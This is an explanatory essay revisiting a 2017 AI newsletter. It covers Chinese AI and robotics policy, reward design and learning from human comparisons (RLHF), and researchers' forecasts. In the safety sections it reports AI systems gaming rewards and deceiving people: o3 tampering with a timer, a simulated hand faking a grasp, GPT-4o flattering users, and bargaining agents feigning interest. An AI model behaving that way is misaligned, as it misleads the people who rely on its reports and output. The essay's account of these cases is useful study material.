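Some Chinese policies on AI and robotics predate AlphaGo's first public success. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in May 2015, gave priority to robots. In July 2015 the State Council included AI among the eleven fields of its Internet Plus programme. AlphaGo did not play Fan Hui until that October, and DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in Seoul, but they had probably begun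 work on it before he lost.

AlphaGo could still have been a Sputnik moment for China despite these policies. The United States had announced its own satellite project in 1955, before Sputnik made that effort larger and more urgent. AlphaGo may have had the same effect on China's AI efforts, but it was not the only foreign development that worried Chinese strategists. According to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, they thought they were behind because the Obama administration had issued three white papers on AI in 2016. Many Western observers then took China's 2017 plan as a sign that their own countries had to catch up with China.

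The Seoul match therefore probably added urgency to a policy that was already under way. Clark's weaker statement, that DeepMind's "demonstrations" (plural) "helped provoke" the strategy, holds up, but his opening sentence was too strong.

### China in 2026

As of December 2026, American companies offer the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American leaders. The gap was wider when the plan came out. China scored about half as high as the United States on Ding's index of AI capability, published in 2018. In July 2025, Clark called Kimi 2, from the Beijing company Moonshot, "a great Chinese open weight model" in *Import AI 421*.

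Americans and Chinese disagree about how much of this progress comes from copying. One form of copying is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark now has a direct interest in the dispute.

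In November 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed ("China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..."). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because although it provides good training data, a company still has to design its network and find enough chips to train it.

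Chips are harder for China to obtain. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese companies have turned partly to domestic designs. In May 2025, Clark reported that Huawei had trained a large language model on 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. This shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that they match NVIDIA's in speed or cost.

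China's position is strongest in robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, or 54 percent of all those installed worldwide. Chinese manufacturers also outsold foreign ones in China for the first time. Roemisch had worried about Fanuc's American market, but foreign robot makers have lost their lead in China first.

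State support is only part of the reason. The Berlin research institute MERICS also points to China's large car and electronics industries, its growing labour shortage and its rising wages. It reported that Chinese companies made up more than half of the exhibitors in the humanoid robot section of the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026.

Tech Buzz China, a newsletter whose publishers run factory tours, argues that China's humanoid robots are not ready yet. It says local governments are the main builders of the humanoid industry. Humanoids need many of the same batteries, motors and sensors as electric cars, and the carmakers NIO, Xpeng and Xiaomi have all announced or released humanoid projects.

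## What did the newsletter report on robot learning and AI safety?

Several of the papers Clark covered that spring dealt with the difficulty of writing reward functions, which reinforcement learning needs. For most useful tasks, nobody knows how to write a good one. A game of Go has a clear winner, but a robot that cleans tables would need a formula that turns camera images and joint angles into a score for cleanliness. A slightly wrong formula wastes time in a laboratory, and safety researchers worry that the same mistake in a much more capable system could do serious harm.

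### Robot arms and toy bricks

In issue 38, Clark described simulated robot arms at DeepMind that learned to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. He reported that training took as little as 10 hours on 16 simulated robots. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) gives the same figure. The arms needed fewer than 10 million steps of a twentieth of a second each, which is about 139 hours of movement, or just under nine hours per robot.

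The researchers first tried the simplest reward, 1 for a stacked brick and 0 for anything else. The arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick. They then added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, and the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second.

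Some of the reward functions were faulty, and the arms learned unexpected behavior from them. One arm held its brick without stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. Another flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of this work. They began each training attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. Some attempts began only a few movements from success, so the arm could learn from the simple reward of 1 for a stacked brick. Training took less than an hour on 16 robots. Clark left this result out, although the training was about ten times faster than in the result he reported. The method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

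Clark compared success rates from two different tasks. He wrote that learning from vision alone worked about 80 percent of the time, against around 95 percent when the program received hard-coded information such as the brick's position. The higher figure, 95.5 percent, is for the full stacking task, while the 80 percent is for grasping a brick. The arm grasped the brick 99.2 percent of the time when it was given the brick's position, so relying on vision lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, rather than the roughly 15 in Clark's comparison. The paper has no success rate for stacking by vision.

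A person can sometimes show a robot what to do instead of writing a reward function. In issue 43, Clark briefly mentioned an OpenAI system that could reproduce a behaviour after a single demonstration. Someone wearing a headset stacked virtual blocks, and a real robot arm then built the same stacks from a different starting arrangement. One demonstration was enough only because the network had already trained on thousands of others. Two issues later, Clark welcomed a dataset of people playing five Atari games for about 45 hours in total, which researchers could use to train agents by imitation.

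In issue 43, he gave more space to a Berkeley agent that could learn without any outside reward. It rewarded itself for reaching situations it had failed to predict, which helps an agent explore but does not direct it toward what people want done. An agent rewarded for anything unpredictable would keep watching the static on an untuned television, which is always new, so the researchers had theirs predict only features relevant to its own actions. It learned to walk down corridors and explore distant rooms in the video game Doom.

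By 2026, many robotics labs were training one large network on demonstrations of many tasks, often starting from a model that already handled images and text.

### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard both to demonstrate and to score. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper from issue 47.

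The method trains an agent and a reward model at the same time. As the agent acts, the program selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared. The reward model is a neural network that learns from these judgments to predict a reward for every step the agent takes. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips for people to compare.

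To learn from a choice between clips A and B, the reward model needs a way to turn rewards into a prediction about the person:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If they are 2 and 1, the probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Elo ratings in chess work similarly.

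People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, split evenly between the two clips. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted people's choices:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A preferred) + μ_B log P(B preferred)]

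The sum runs over all the comparisons so far. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are 0.5. If the predicted probability for A is 0.71, the comparison adds 0.35 to the loss when the person chose A and 1.23 when the person chose B. A confident wrong prediction adds the most to the loss.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. They trained several reward models at once and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This was meant to save effort, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

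### What the comparisons achieved

The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did almost as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always gave the correct answer, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

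Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck.

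Each experiment needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and computing cost about $25.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The task had no predefined reward function. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so it is unclear whether people unfamiliar with the system could have taught the robots as quickly.

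A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already compared. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent soon moved on to behaviour unlike any that people had compared. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people can rate such behaviour as worse when it appears.

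People can also misjudge what they see. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI described a simulated robot that placed its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Christiano and colleagues thank Clark for reading a draft, so he knew the paper well. He gave it two sentences in issue 47, where he wrote that the agents learn to do what "they think humans will approve of". This fairly describes a reward model, but he did not mention the comparisons. Clark explained the idea more fully that autumn in issue 62, while covering Google researchers who had used human feedback to improve synthetic images. He noted that "neither party may know exactly what they're optimizing" the algorithm to do. He meant this as a strength, since people don't have to define their goal in advance, but it is also a weakness because they may not notice when the reward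 model has learned the wrong goal.

### From backflips to chatbots

Most questions have no formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers including Christiano used such comparisons to train a language model to summarise text. In early 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. People ranked several answers to the same request, a reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model trained on the reward model's scores. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in nearly the same way. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

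The weaknesses seen in 2017 also affect language models. If a language model trains for too long on a reward model's scores, it learns to give answers that score well but that people dislike, so developers usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. People also disagree about which answer is better, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) tries to address.

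People sometimes approve of behavior that is harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this had weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers rely less on human comparisons. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model at that stage because R1 might learn to exploit it, but used one later to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

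Automatic checks reintroduce the problem of badly written reward functions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program faster, had tampered with the timer instead. Human comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no simple test can measure.

### Deception, secrecy and other safety items

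The Facebook agents in issue 47 also learned to deceive without being taught to. Two agents bargained in English over a few objects, such as books and hats, which each valued differently. Some agents pretended to want an object that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Their reward depended on the deal they got, not on whether they were honest. Clark did not explain how the deception worked.

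In issue 46, Clark described Latent Attention Networks, which researchers at Brown University developed to find out what other networks respond to. These networks learn how much noise each part of an input can take before another network's output changes. The parts that tolerate little noise matter most to the output. Clark thought the method could become "a handy tool for AI diagnosticians".

In July, he covered a more direct form of human control, in which a person watched Atari agents for 4.5 hours and blocked disastrous moves. The system learned from these interventions to block such moves itself.

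In issue 41, Clark reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group in Berkeley, would keep some new work private until at least late 2017. The institute feared that publishing it might slightly speed up the arrival of general AI. It made secrecy the default for its new research in 2018, and in 2020 it said that the main line of this work had largely failed.

Issue 42 came out just after malware spread around the world using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had exploited. Clark imagined governments stockpiling AI exploits in the same way, such as new kinds of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misread them. He thought this was still a few years off and suggested that AI companies might eventually agree on rules against it.

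Brundage's guide to careers in AI policy, which Clark called "exhaustive", offered practical advice to people who wanted to work on such questions.

### When did researchers expect AI to do their jobs?

In issue 45, Clark listed five forecasts from the survey of 352 AI researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey team had written to 1,634 people who published at two leading conferences in 2015, and the replies came in May and June 2016, a year before Clark wrote about the results. Two of Clark's five dates differ from the paper's, and the paper's text gives only regional figures for a third.

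| Milestone | Clark's date | Date in the paper | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but did not show it could do this |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 2028 | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero did not meet this condition |
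| Replace a retail salesperson | 2030 | 2031 | Not reached |
| Replace an AI researcher | 2100 | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents studied | Not reached, but AI does part of the work |

The survey's respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The respondents' forecast for AI routinely proving publishable theorems was 2059. AI systems solved major open problems in 2026, although the 2059 milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems.

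Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2022, and to assemble any Lego set by 2024, but neither happened on time.

Clark wrote "How convenient!" next to the date for replacing AI researchers. The respondents expected machines to match surgeons by 2053 but thought their own jobs would last at least four decades longer. Self-interest may have influenced their answers, but so did the wording of the questions. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave even odds within 45 years, or by about 2061. When they asked other respondents about every occupation, the answer was 122 years. "Every task" includes AI research, so the 2061 forecast contradicts the survey's later date for replacing AI researchers.

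Some forecasters now expect that date to come much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

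The new forecast is the judgement of a small group, while the 2016 figures came from a broad survey, and the two use different definitions. But even if the new forecast is 50 years too early, the event would still come before 2100. The forecast rests largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic, Clark's company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.
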